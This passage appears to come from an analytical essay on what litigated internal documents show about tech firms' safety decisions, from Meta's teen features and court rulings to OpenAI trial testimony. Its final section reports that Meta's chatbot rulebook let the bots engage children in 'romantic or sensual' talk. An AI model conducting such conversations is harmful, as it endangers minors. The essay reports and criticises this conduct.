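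The plaintiffs accuse Snap of putting "PR and communications for parental perception" ahead of mental health research. Snap replied that the allegations "fundamentally misrepresent our platform", which opens to a camera instead of a feed and has no public likes. The point about design is fair, but it does not answer the accusation about research. Answering that would require comparing Snap's budgets for the two kinds of work.

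A tool can serve a firm's reputation and still protect people, so whether people use it and whether it helps them matter more than why the firm built it. Teen Accounts were part of Meta's "public affairs strategy", yet the company said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Those teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure does not prove that they like them, but it does show that a feature with a public relations purpose can reach nearly everyone it is meant for.

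### The 17-strike rule and other lenient thresholds

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" before being suspended at the 17th. Her testimony is not the only evidence, since the school districts' brief also cites an internal document on the "17x" rule. Meta told USA Today that it now has a "one strike" policy and immediately removes accounts involved in human exploitation, according to Independent on Saturday's *Unsealed court documents show Meta turned a blind eye to sex trafficking* (2025).

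Meta's reply describes its current policy, but not when the rule changed or why the threshold had been 17. Solicitation can include an adult advertising her own services, and a firm might reasonably treat her more leniently than someone selling a child. But the brief quotes the category as "trafficking of humans for sex", and a rule that covers both allows the trafficker the same 16 violations without suspension. Strikes also count only detected violations, so if Meta caught one in five, an account would commit about 85 before suspension.

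The same internal document describes the area as "severely under-resourced given our SESTA-FOSTA liability", a reference to a 2018 US law that exposes websites to lawsuits over sex trafficking. This points to a shortage of staff, and nothing in the quoted passages suggests that Meta wanted to keep traffickers as users.

Meta's sworn answers in the litigation reveal other thresholds. Its software automatically deleted posts for promoting suicide or self-harm only at a confidence level of 94% or higher. The software that looks for new child sexual abuse material did not delete anything automatically at any confidence level. (Meta checks uploads against databases of known abuse images separately.) In 2021 product managers considered allowing automatic deletion of suspected new material but cited a "high risk" of false positives, harsh penalties for the accused and too few staff to hear appeals.

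These are serious reasons, because a mistake could make an innocent parent lose an account and be reported to the police. It makes sense to have a person check, but the firm has to employ enough people to do it. In March 2020 Zuckerberg told reporters that Meta was "surging" the number of people working on its most sensitive content. In November of that year, the company had only about 30% of the human review capacity it needed for this material.

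Kentucky's complaint includes TikTok's estimates of the share of forbidden material its moderators missed, which the company called leakage. The rates included 35.71% for "normalization of pedophilia", 39.13% for "minor physical abuse" and 100% for "fetishizing minors". These percentages may come from very small samples, since five posts out of 14 is 35.71% and nine out of 23 is 39.13%. The 100% could be based on a thousand posts or only one. The complaint is good evidence that TikTok knew its moderators missed forbidden material, but readers would need the sample sizes to judge how much.

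Firms also choose which mistakes to worry about. Meta's longtime head of content policy testified in New Mexico that leaving up some violating posts for days was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*. That priority might be right for a disputed political post, but it would be much harder to defend for a threat against a child.

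People with no stake in a company's growth can support leniency. When Meta softened its penalties for less serious violations in 2023, its Oversight Board "welcomed" the change, Fortune (2023) reported. The board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation, had shown months earlier that it was willing to criticize the company, when it described Meta's special treatment of prominent accounts as "structured to satisfy business interests".

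### Public figures that leave things out

Meta published an upper limit of 0.05% for content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, while 6.7% of users in an internal survey said that in the past week they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Much of the gap arises because the first figure measures content and the second measures people. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, made a related point about a finding that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. He said it reflected users' answers and not a review of posts, Tech Digest reported. But a former employee testified that the published data gave a "deliberately incomplete picture", which a firm can do even when every number it publishes is accurate.

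Uber's two sets of figures are easier to compare because both are counts of reports. The company's public safety reports listed 12,522 serious sexual assaults in the United States from 2017 through 2022. The New York Times found that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct over the same period, about 32 times as many.

Uber answered that about three quarters of those reports concerned less serious behavior, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance, and that it had not checked them all for accuracy. It also noted that it had provided 6.3 billion trips, which works out to about one report per 15,700 trips. Without the less serious reports, about 100,000 remain, eight times the published figure. That figure covered only the most serious categories of assault, so it could be accurate and still give passengers little idea of how often drivers or other riders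 behave badly.

Snap's internal count of sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's intimate pictures, was probably too low. In November 2022 employees discussed receiving about 10,000 reports a month. According to New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, they thought these were likely a small fraction of the abuse. Victims are often too ashamed or frightened to report it. Snap disputes the state's account and says it designed the app to make minors hard for strangers to find. To tell whether that design works, Snap would need to know how the strangers first made contact, and not just the number of reports.

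Amazon's injury rates are the exception. Amazon could not choose its own definition of an injury, because American employers must record workplace injuries under federal definitions. Large warehouses must also send their totals to the government, which publishes them, so outsiders could compare Amazon with other employers before Project Soteria became public. Amazon and its critics still argue about which warehouses make a fair comparison.

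### When a firm accepted the loss

Besides turning off messages for younger teenagers, TikTok removed more than 21 million suspected underage accounts in three months of 2024. Its public enforcement reports list millions of such removals every quarter from early 2021, starting with about seven million. These figures do not fit the claim by the plaintiffs' lawyers that TikTok did this only when it faced a ban in the United States. The threat of a ban may have sped up the removals, but TikTok was already giving up users.

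Meta extended private accounts to all teenagers in 2024, although an employee had reported that a weaker version reduced teenagers' use. By then, most US states had sued the company. Its response to an Arkansas law suggests how much legal pressure mattered. After the state required age verification, Meta built a tool that was "ready for launch", then paused it when the law changed.

A safety measure is just as real when a firm adopts it under outside pressure, and pressure may be the only way to get a measure that would put the firm at a disadvantage if its rivals did nothing. But a firm that acts mostly under threat will probably protect users less where regulators are weak. Voluntary sacrifices may also be more common than these documents suggest, because they don't lead to lawsuits.

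### Choice, incentives or hindsight

Three explanations could account for these patterns. People in charge may have understood the harm and chosen growth anyway. Incentives may have led to the same result without anyone making that choice. Or reasonable people may have disagreed about uncertain evidence, and their decisions may look bad only because we know what came next.

The filters are the strongest evidence of deliberate choice. Zuckerberg made the decision himself after most of the experts had favored a ban, and growth was among the stated considerations. The 2009 exchange about parental controls looks more like ordinary disagreement about what to build first. Project Daisy, Meta's test of hiding like counts, is harder to classify. Platformer reported that the company has long maintained the results were inconclusive. The evidence on whether users felt better was mixed, but Meta's researchers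 found a statistically significant drop in how often people compared likes, and one employee called hiding the counts "one of the clearest things" Meta could do for well-being.

Take a Break fits the second explanation. Volichenko testified that people feared a default setting would cause large declines in use, which several levels of leadership would then have to report upward and explain. People in that chain could oppose the default because they disliked explaining a decline to their boss, even if none of them cared more about growth than about teenagers.

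Incentives seem to explain more of the cases than the other two explanations do, mainly because similar decisions recur under different executives and in businesses as different as video apps and warehouses. But incentives do not excuse executives who set growth limits and refuse exceptions for safety.

Different records would help to test each explanation. Bonus rules and performance reviews would show what managers stood to lose by accepting a drop in use. A complete list of the warnings staff raised in one year, including warnings of problems that never materialized, would show how easy it was to recognize the serious ones at the time. Another test is what a firm did when it no longer expected a safety feature to reduce revenue or use. Meta expected the optional version of Take a Break to have no effect on revenue or time spent, and it launched that version. This suggests that Meta chose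 not to turn the feature on by default because of the expected losses, rather than doubts about reminders in general.

The reply Volichenko's team received when it asked for the default is the document most likely to settle that case. If the person who refused accepted that the reminders would help many more teenagers but still put the metrics first, the refusal was a deliberate choice. If they cited only the limit on lost use, that would point to incentives. If they argued that automatic reminders would annoy teenagers without changing their habits, and someone had tested that idea, Meta could reasonably claim that this was an honest disagreement.

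## What court rulings, verdicts and settlements add

Lawyers can ask someone under oath why they refused the default that Volichenko's team wanted, and jurors can decide whether to believe the answer. But the juries and judges who ruled on Meta in 2026 mostly decided narrower questions than whether it knew of harm and chose growth, and the states' federal case ended before a jury decided anything.

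### What each kind of outcome decides

| Outcome | What someone had to decide | What it adds to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nothing yet; the plaintiff makes accusations | Pointers to documents worth finding |
| Summary-judgment order | Whether a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion | Quotations, and a judge's view of what they might support |
| Jury verdict | Whether certain facts are more likely than not | Answers to the questions on the form, without reasons |
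| Judge's findings after a trial | The same | Reasons, with the exhibits behind them |
| Settlement | Whether both sides prefer a deal to a trial | Promises about the future, often with no admission |

The usual standard of proof in a civil trial is the balance of probabilities, meaning that a fact must be shown to be more likely true than not. A verdict therefore doesn't show whether the jurors were 51% or 99% sure.

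The standard also applies to each question separately. Suppose jurors thought each of the four claims about harm, knowledge, remedy and motive was 70% likely. They could accept all four, even though the chance that all were true would be only 24% if the claims were independent. The real figure would be higher because the claims are related, but it could still be below half, so it matters which questions a jury answered.

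### The June order in Oakland

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to reject the states' claims without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers read the evidence in the states' favor for that ruling, so the employee messages she quoted are not findings.

To take their whole deception claim to trial, the states also needed to show a real dispute about only one of the more than a hundred statements they alleged were deceptive. Neither side had given the judge the full list. Her order therefore can't show how many of Meta's public statements a jury would have found misleading.

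Meta argued that social media addiction is not an established condition because the two main diagnostic manuals do not list it. The judge answered that Meta had denied addiction in general terms, without mentioning any diagnosis. An ordinary person could take those denials to mean that the apps were not designed to make teenagers use them compulsively.

She also declined to separate "addictive" use from "excessive", "problematic" or "compulsive" use, because the experts and Meta's own documents use the words interchangeably. That was reasonable for deciding whether to hold a trial, but the distinction matters a great deal for measuring harm, as Facebook's survey of problematic use showed.

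Meta also argued that its executives' statements to Congress were protected under a doctrine that shields people who petition the government. The judge rejected this argument because the states had evidence that Meta later spread such statements to the public. Meta's public relations plans therefore had some legal importance, because they showed that the statements were also meant for an audience outside Congress.

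The order did settle that Meta had not followed the notice and parental consent rules in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law about data from children under 13. Meta did not dispute this because it argued that the rules did not apply to it. The judge left that question for trial.

An earlier ruling had limited the unfair design claims against Meta to three kinds of features: filters that alter people's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's option to hold multiple accounts. The judge did this partly because of Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what users post. The ruling left out the refusal to make teenagers' accounts private by default, which is one of the best-documented decisions in the files. A firm can therefore avoid liability for a decision for reasons unrelated to the strength of the documents.

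### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman for negligence and failure to warn. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of that, or $4.2 million, to Meta. The 70% is Meta's share of the award, not a measure of how much of her illness Instagram caused.

On a negligence claim, a California jury must decide whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. On a failure-to-warn claim, it must decide whether the company knew, or reasonably should have known, of a danger that users would not recognize, and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. Jurors can answer yes to all of these questions without believing that any executive knew of the danger. They also don't have to decide that the company acted to grow, though evidence of that may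 influence them.

Meta's main argument about causation was that the plaintiff's troubles began before she used Instagram. Even if so, Instagram could still have made them worse. Under California law, a substantial factor in causing harm must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only or largest cause. So the jury could have accepted much of what Meta said about her life and still found against the company.

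A verdict about one person is also poor evidence about the average teenager. The plaintiff might have been unusually vulnerable, or her lawyers might have picked her case because it was strong. Likewise, a verdict for Meta would not show that Instagram is safe for everyone else.

The trial judge rejected the companies' request to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July. Appeals courts mostly look for legal mistakes and seldom weigh the evidence again. If Meta wins because the trial judge gave the jury the wrong instructions, for example, the plaintiff could lose her award, but the internal documents would be as informative as before.

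### The jury in New Mexico

New Mexico's case against Meta bore more directly on what the company knew, because it concerned what Meta had told the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors considered whether specific statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and others had misled users about safety. They saw internal correspondence and reports, and heard from executives, engineers, whistleblowers, and teachers who had dealt with sextortion schemes aimed at their students.

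On March 24 the jury found against Meta, concluding that the company knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Fortune (2026). This is a much stronger finding about what the company knew than the Los Angeles claims required.

The size of the award depended on how many violations the jury counted. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because nobody properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, records 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million.

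Nobody can count such people directly, because that would require knowing what each teenager would have done after a warning. According to Meta's data, New Mexico had an average of about 180,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 from 2018 to 2024, so 75,000 is about 42% of a typical month's users. It is a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram in those years, because new ones kept joining.

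The state could have received much more. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) put the possible penalties at over $2 billion. The jury applied the maximum penalty to each violation it found, so it must have limited the award by finding fewer violations. One juror told Newsday (2026) that she thought each child was worth the maximum. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

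### The judge's findings in New Mexico

In the second phase, the judge decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. After hearing three more weeks of evidence in May, the judge ruled on August 6 and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money is for services such as prevention and screening over five years, although Fortune called it a penalty.

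This ruling is more useful than a verdict for studying the documents, because the judge explained the findings and cited an exhibit or page of testimony for most of them. Meta's internal documents appear mainly as evidence of how it designed its products and what it knew about contact between adults and children.

On design, the judge cited a May 2020 presentation that called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens". One graphic had arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, then to less time spent. This is good evidence that Meta's staff understood how notifications kept teenagers coming back. An August 2022 presentation on late-night use reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be asleep. Those figures describe behavior, so they avoid some weaknesses of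 surveys, but they don't show why the teenagers were awake.

On teenagers' contact with adults, the judge cited a June 2019 document reporting that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens." Interpreting this requires the same figure for ordinary adults. If teenagers made up 5% of the accounts Instagram recommended to ordinary adults, its software was steering groomers toward teenagers. If they made up 25%, the software was treating groomers much like other adults, which would still be alarming but would require a different remedy.

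In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that Meta's People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. This is one employee's figure and may be a rough estimate. If it was right, Meta could have prevented up to four-fifths of those connections by no longer recommending adults and minors to each other, so the chat is evidence about a possible remedy as well as about what Meta knew.

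The judge's evidence of causation was weaker. The section of the ruling headed "Problematic social media use is a cause of the youth mental health crisis" cites two advisories by the US Surgeon General and testimony by the addiction specialist Anna Lembke that more patients were coming in with digital addictions. One of the advisories links frequent social media use to poor diet and tobacco use, a correlation that could have many explanations. The section cites no randomized experiments.

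The state also showed that major depressive episodes among New Mexico's youth more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. But this trend doesn't separate the effect of social media from the effects of other changes in those years.

The judge acknowledged other causes. Both sides had introduced evidence that genes, family, neighborhoods and public policy affect mental health, and the ruling lists abuse, neglect and exposure to violence as particular risks for children in New Mexico. This is consistent with the finding, since the judge called social media use "a cause" and not the only one. But the ruling does not settle how much of the crisis would remain without Meta. The pooled randomized trials are better evidence of the size of the effect.

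Some of the harm figures also cover far more than Meta's services. An expert estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico suffered sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, which would include abuse on other companies' services.

The two awards come to $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit by Fortune's figure. In October, a New Mexico jury reached a far larger verdict of $25 billion in a case about whether Meta had misled users on privacy, as PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) and Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reported. The verdict may affect how much people trust Meta's public statements, but it is not a finding about harm to teenagers.

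### How much Meta agreed to pay, and to whom

The federal trial in Oakland opened on August 18. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a test trial for four of the states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Eight days later, Meta and the states asked the judge to approve a settlement, and she approved it the same day.

News reports disagree about how many states settled. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) gave 27, while PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gave 47. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* distinguishes the 33 states that sued in 2023, the 29 that remained at trial and the 51 attorneys general who joined the settlement, which explains much of the confusion.

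The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) confirms the higher count. It lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. The figure of 27 appears to be a mistake, because the State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) names 29 states as plaintiffs.

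Reports of the sum differ less. The California Attorney General announced "up to $17 billion" over ten years, MLex gave $17.1 billion, and PPC Land calculated a maximum of $17.2 billion from the exhibits. These differences matter less than the fact that part of the money is contingent. California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, so more than a quarter of its maximum is not guaranteed. If the other states' shares work the same way, only about $12 billion is guaranteed from Meta.

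New Mexico won $942 million, roughly eight to twelve times as much per resident as California will get, though Meta could still get that amount reduced on appeal.

### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement covers several of the measures that Meta's employees had argued about for years. It bans the cosmetic surgery filters for minors. By default, it also limits minors to two hours a day and blocks the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must handle 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

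The list also includes like counts, which Project Daisy tested hiding. The California Attorney General describes a ban on showing them to anyone under 18, while PPC Land says Meta must hide them by default. If teenagers can turn the counts back on, the second description is more accurate. Either way, the change will affect many more teenagers than the setting Meta released in 2021, which hardly anyone turned on.

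Meta has six months to make the product changes, which suggests that they are technically feasible. This is some evidence that a remedy was available, though it is weaker for 2019 or 2020, when Meta had less experience estimating users' ages. That limitation hardly applies to a filter that Meta had already banned once.

If other social media platforms accept similar rules, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The most likely reason for this condition is that Meta feared losing teenagers to apps without such limits. That would fit the view that competition, as well as the attitudes of Meta's executives, held back safety measures. But a negotiator for Meta would want this condition whatever the executives thought.

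### What an early settlement keeps out of the record

In the joint motion, Meta disputed the states' claims and maintained that its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times". A firm can have good reason to settle a case it expects to win. If Meta thought it had a one-in-five chance of losing $100 billion, for example, paying $17 billion would save it money on average. So the size of the payment shows that Meta took the risk seriously, but not that its lawyers thought the accusations were true.

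State attorneys general and Meta told the court that they had been negotiating for more than two years, so the talks must have begun by the summer of 2024, well before the public could read most of the documents. The timing of the settlement is therefore not enough to conclude that the exhibits shown in August forced Meta to settle. The trial may have affected the amount or the date. Comparing the parties' offers from before and after August 18 would show how much, but those offers are confidential.

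The judge's approval also leaves open whether Meta deceived anyone, because she had to decide only whether the deal was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law.

Because of the settlement, no jury decided the main disputes in the June order: which of the hundred or more statements were misleading, whether Meta had designed its apps to be addictive, and whether the children's privacy law applied to it. Plaintiffs present their evidence first, so Meta probably had not begun its own case. The public record of the trial therefore contains the states' best documents and whatever Meta's lawyers could add while questioning the states' witnesses, but not the witnesses and studies Meta would have presented.

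The same thing happened on a smaller scale in October, when Meta settled with a teenager during a trial over whether its apps had caused depression and eating disorders (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Had the trial reached a verdict, a second jury would have decided whether the apps had harmed a particular person. Firms can also choose which cases to settle, and if they settle the ones they are most likely to lose, the remaining verdicts will make them look better than they are. But plaintiffs with weak cases also have reasons to settle, which could make the remaining verdicts look worse for firms.

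### What the auditor can and cannot examine

The states got an independent auditor instead of a verdict. The California Attorney General says the auditor will have broad access to information, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. Swift (2026) reported that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is keeping its promises. New Mexico won at trial, but its court order did not include an auditor.

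The auditor could avoid some of the problems with leaked and litigated documents. According to Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, the auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and engineers, and will be chosen by someone other than Meta. An auditor can ask engineers what a slide meant while people still remember, and can examine ordinary decisions as well as those that prompted complaints.

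However, the agreement protects privileged and confidential material, so the auditor may not see what Meta's lawyers advised, and the public may not see much of what the auditor learns. Live Science also objects that the agreement relies on Meta's own definitions of important terms and does not require detailed public disclosure. If Meta defines "harmful content" narrowly, it could meet the six-hour target while leaving out many posts that upset teenagers.

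The agreement also keeps the auditor from investigating past events, such as why Zuckerberg let the cosmetic filters return in 2020 or who refused private accounts that August. Meta had reason to want this limit, since it was paying to end a dispute about its past. The states had less to lose because they had already obtained many of the older records in discovery, but those records are still incomplete, and the auditor won't fill the gaps.

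The auditor could still help show, indirectly, whether stronger defaults would have helped teenagers. If Meta introduces the new limits at different times in different places, the auditor could compare teenagers' late-night use, reports of unwanted contact and well-being in places with the limits and places still without them. A clear improvement with the limits would suggest that some of the rejected measures would have worked, while no improvement would support those at Meta who doubted them. Outsiders would learn the result only if Meta or the states agreed to publish it.

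## What documents from AI developers have shown so far

Documents from AI developers have become public by the same routes as Meta's social media records, but fewer of them concern harm to users. Lawyers request documents relevant to their claims, so lawsuits produce emails about money and control when the dispute is over a charity's purpose, or about books when it is over piracy. These emails mention safety only in passing. Lawsuits about safety rely mostly on evidence other than internal documents, except where the defendant is Meta.

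### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission in order to make money. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) draws on thousands of pages the court unsealed in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman and two former board members. The trial opened in Oakland in late April before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is also the judge in the states' case against Meta.

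One exhibit is a June 2015 email, sent before OpenAI existed, in which Altman gave Musk a plan for an AI lab and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported Musk's testimony that he was talking to "anyone and everyone" about the dangers of AI, so Altman had reason to stress safety to him whatever Altman thought. The email is good evidence of what Altman proposed, but not of how OpenAI later treated safety reviews.

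In a video deposition that jurors watched on May 6, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that checked whether new models were safe enough to release. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

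Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". That makes her account stronger than a suspicion, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon. A message from Kwon at the time would be better evidence than anybody's memory of the conversation. Murati also runs a rival AI company, so she may have an interest in the case, though she was answering under oath.

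Whether the model was reviewed is less certain. AI Directory, a minor website, reported that Murati made sure it went through the safety board anyway. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model announced in November 2023, without a safety review after falsely saying that it didn't need one. The two accounts are probably about the same model, and if so they can't both be right. The board's dated record of any review would show which is correct. If Murati did send the model for review, her testimony is evidence that Altman tried to avoid a safeguard and failed.

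Molo presented his version to the jury partly through an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Molo asked Schizer to assume that the release had happened as he described. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Because the question was hypothetical, his answer is not evidence that the release happened that way. Readers of a news story about his opinion would need testimony from a witness who saw the release to judge whether Molo's description was accurate.

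Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said that people in India had used a version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the deployment safety board reviewed it. A Business Insider article on the trial, reposted by SarkariForms, included this kind of story among several about products that launched without proper review. If Campbell is right, a model could reach the public without the board's approval. It is unclear who allowed the test, how many people it reached or whether the model harmed them. Microsoft may have acted without asking, in which case OpenAI failed to control its partner.

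Campbell also said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. In 2024 she learned that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, and the Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping such AI under human control. She left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do this work. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission without it, Piedmont Exedra reported.

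Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she acknowledged that developing commercial AI products takes a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI obtained through deals with Microsoft, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyers' point was that a company can need revenue to do safety research on powerful models at all. This is a serious argument, and it makes a general shift toward products weak evidence of neglect of safety. Comparing the number of people doing safety work at OpenAI before and after the two teams closed would be more informative, since the company offered the teams' members other jobs and some may have continued the same work elsewhere.

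OpenAI and several of its witnesses denied that it had abandoned safety. Its "chief futurist" testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety at a company meeting, MLex reported. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk also failed to keep the safety record of his own AI company, xAI, out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). The evidence about Musk is relevant to whether he sued out of concern for safety, but not to whether Murati told the truth.

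Safety also featured in the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss him, said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her complaint was that Altman kept information from the board that was supposed to oversee him, whereas with Meta the question is often whether a warning reached the person in charge. The directors' ignorance of a problem would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI's management didn't know about it.

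In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer, Molo, told jurors that OpenAI's leaders had failed to prioritize safety as the company's founding charter required. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, accused Musk's side of neglecting "common sense and the law and the evidence".

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict. The jurors "did not rule on the merits" (Fortune, 2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's founders or whether Musk had behaved badly himself, as OpenAI argued in its defense, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Because the verdict included no finding on how OpenAI treated safety, it neither supports nor undermines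 Murati's and Campbell's accounts.

### What the copyright cases went looking for

Publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copying their work to train AI models. The companies' main defense is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the copy harms the market for the original, so the plaintiffs had a strong reason to search for employees who thought it would.

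A memorandum unsealed on September 17, 2026, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that AI products posed an "existential threat" to publishers. He called the products "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, wrote that the copying might be the "largest theft of labor in human history". Katz (2026) reported both statements in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*.

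Turley's message is more valuable than Hecht's, though less quotable. Turley ran the product and was predicting its effect on a particular group of businesses, which he was well placed to judge. Hecht is a scientist, and "theft" is a legal and moral conclusion. Both quotations come from the publishers' memorandum, which puts them on the third rung of the ladder of sources, and a reader would want to see what each man was replying to. Turley could have been arguing for deals with publishers or explaining why publishers were hostile.

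The Authors Guild's *Unsealed Briefs in Authors’ Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) goes further and says in its headline that top executives knew their "mass book piracy" was illegal. The guild is suing OpenAI, and "knew" assumes that the conduct was illegal, which is in dispute. An executive can know that a lawyer sees a risk, or that a website is full of pirated books, and still believe that training a model on the books is lawful. In June 2025 two federal judges, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, called such training highly transformative, as OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* points out. OpenAI is also a party and cites rulings that favor it, but the two decisions at least show that the belief was not absurd.

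OpenAI says it has formed partnerships with more than 20 publications, so it could evidently reach agreements with some of the firms whose work it used. Reaching agreements with every newspaper, novelist and blogger on the web would be much harder.

These documents are good evidence that people at OpenAI and Microsoft expected to hurt publishers, but they contain little about the safety of ChatGPT's users. Turley's phrase "existential threat" referred to a threat to newspapers' income, so it does not prove that OpenAI knew its chatbot was dangerous to users. The phrase is easy to misread because people who worry about AI often use it to mean human extinction.

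### Chatbots and minors

The most informative documents on chatbots also come from Meta. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but prohibited them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

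Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. But Reuters reported that legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the rulebook. Both accounts could be true if the people who approved the 200 pages did not read every example closely. The document's editing history would show who wrote the passages and whether anyone objected.

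A rulebook, like a goals document, is strong evidence of what managers wanted. This one shows that somebody at Meta considered romantic conversations between its chatbots and children and wrote down that they were acceptable. It does not show how often such conversations took place. The remedy was unusually simple because Meta could forbid the behavior by changing a sentence, but making a chatbot follow the new rule is harder.

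The rulebook gives no commercial reason for the permission. Horwitz relied on current and former employees for evidence of motive, two of whom said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. That complaint is consistent with wanting people to use the chatbots more, but unnamed sources' memory of a remark is much weaker evidence than a written goal.

In January 2026 Reuters described internal Meta records disclosed in a lawsuit by New Mexico. In messages from early 2024, Meta's child safety staff objected to plans for AI companions capable of romantic talk. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than the staff had proposed, to preserve choice and avoid censorship. In March 2024 an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of AI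 had refused and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not create romantic characters under 18. His reply weakens any claim that Zuckerberg was indifferent to the danger, but it doesn't address the parental control. Meta announced one in October 2025, about 19 months after the message, and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters a few months later, so a remedy was possible. The reasons given in the meeting summary concern speech rather than growth, and showing that they were a pretext would require another document.

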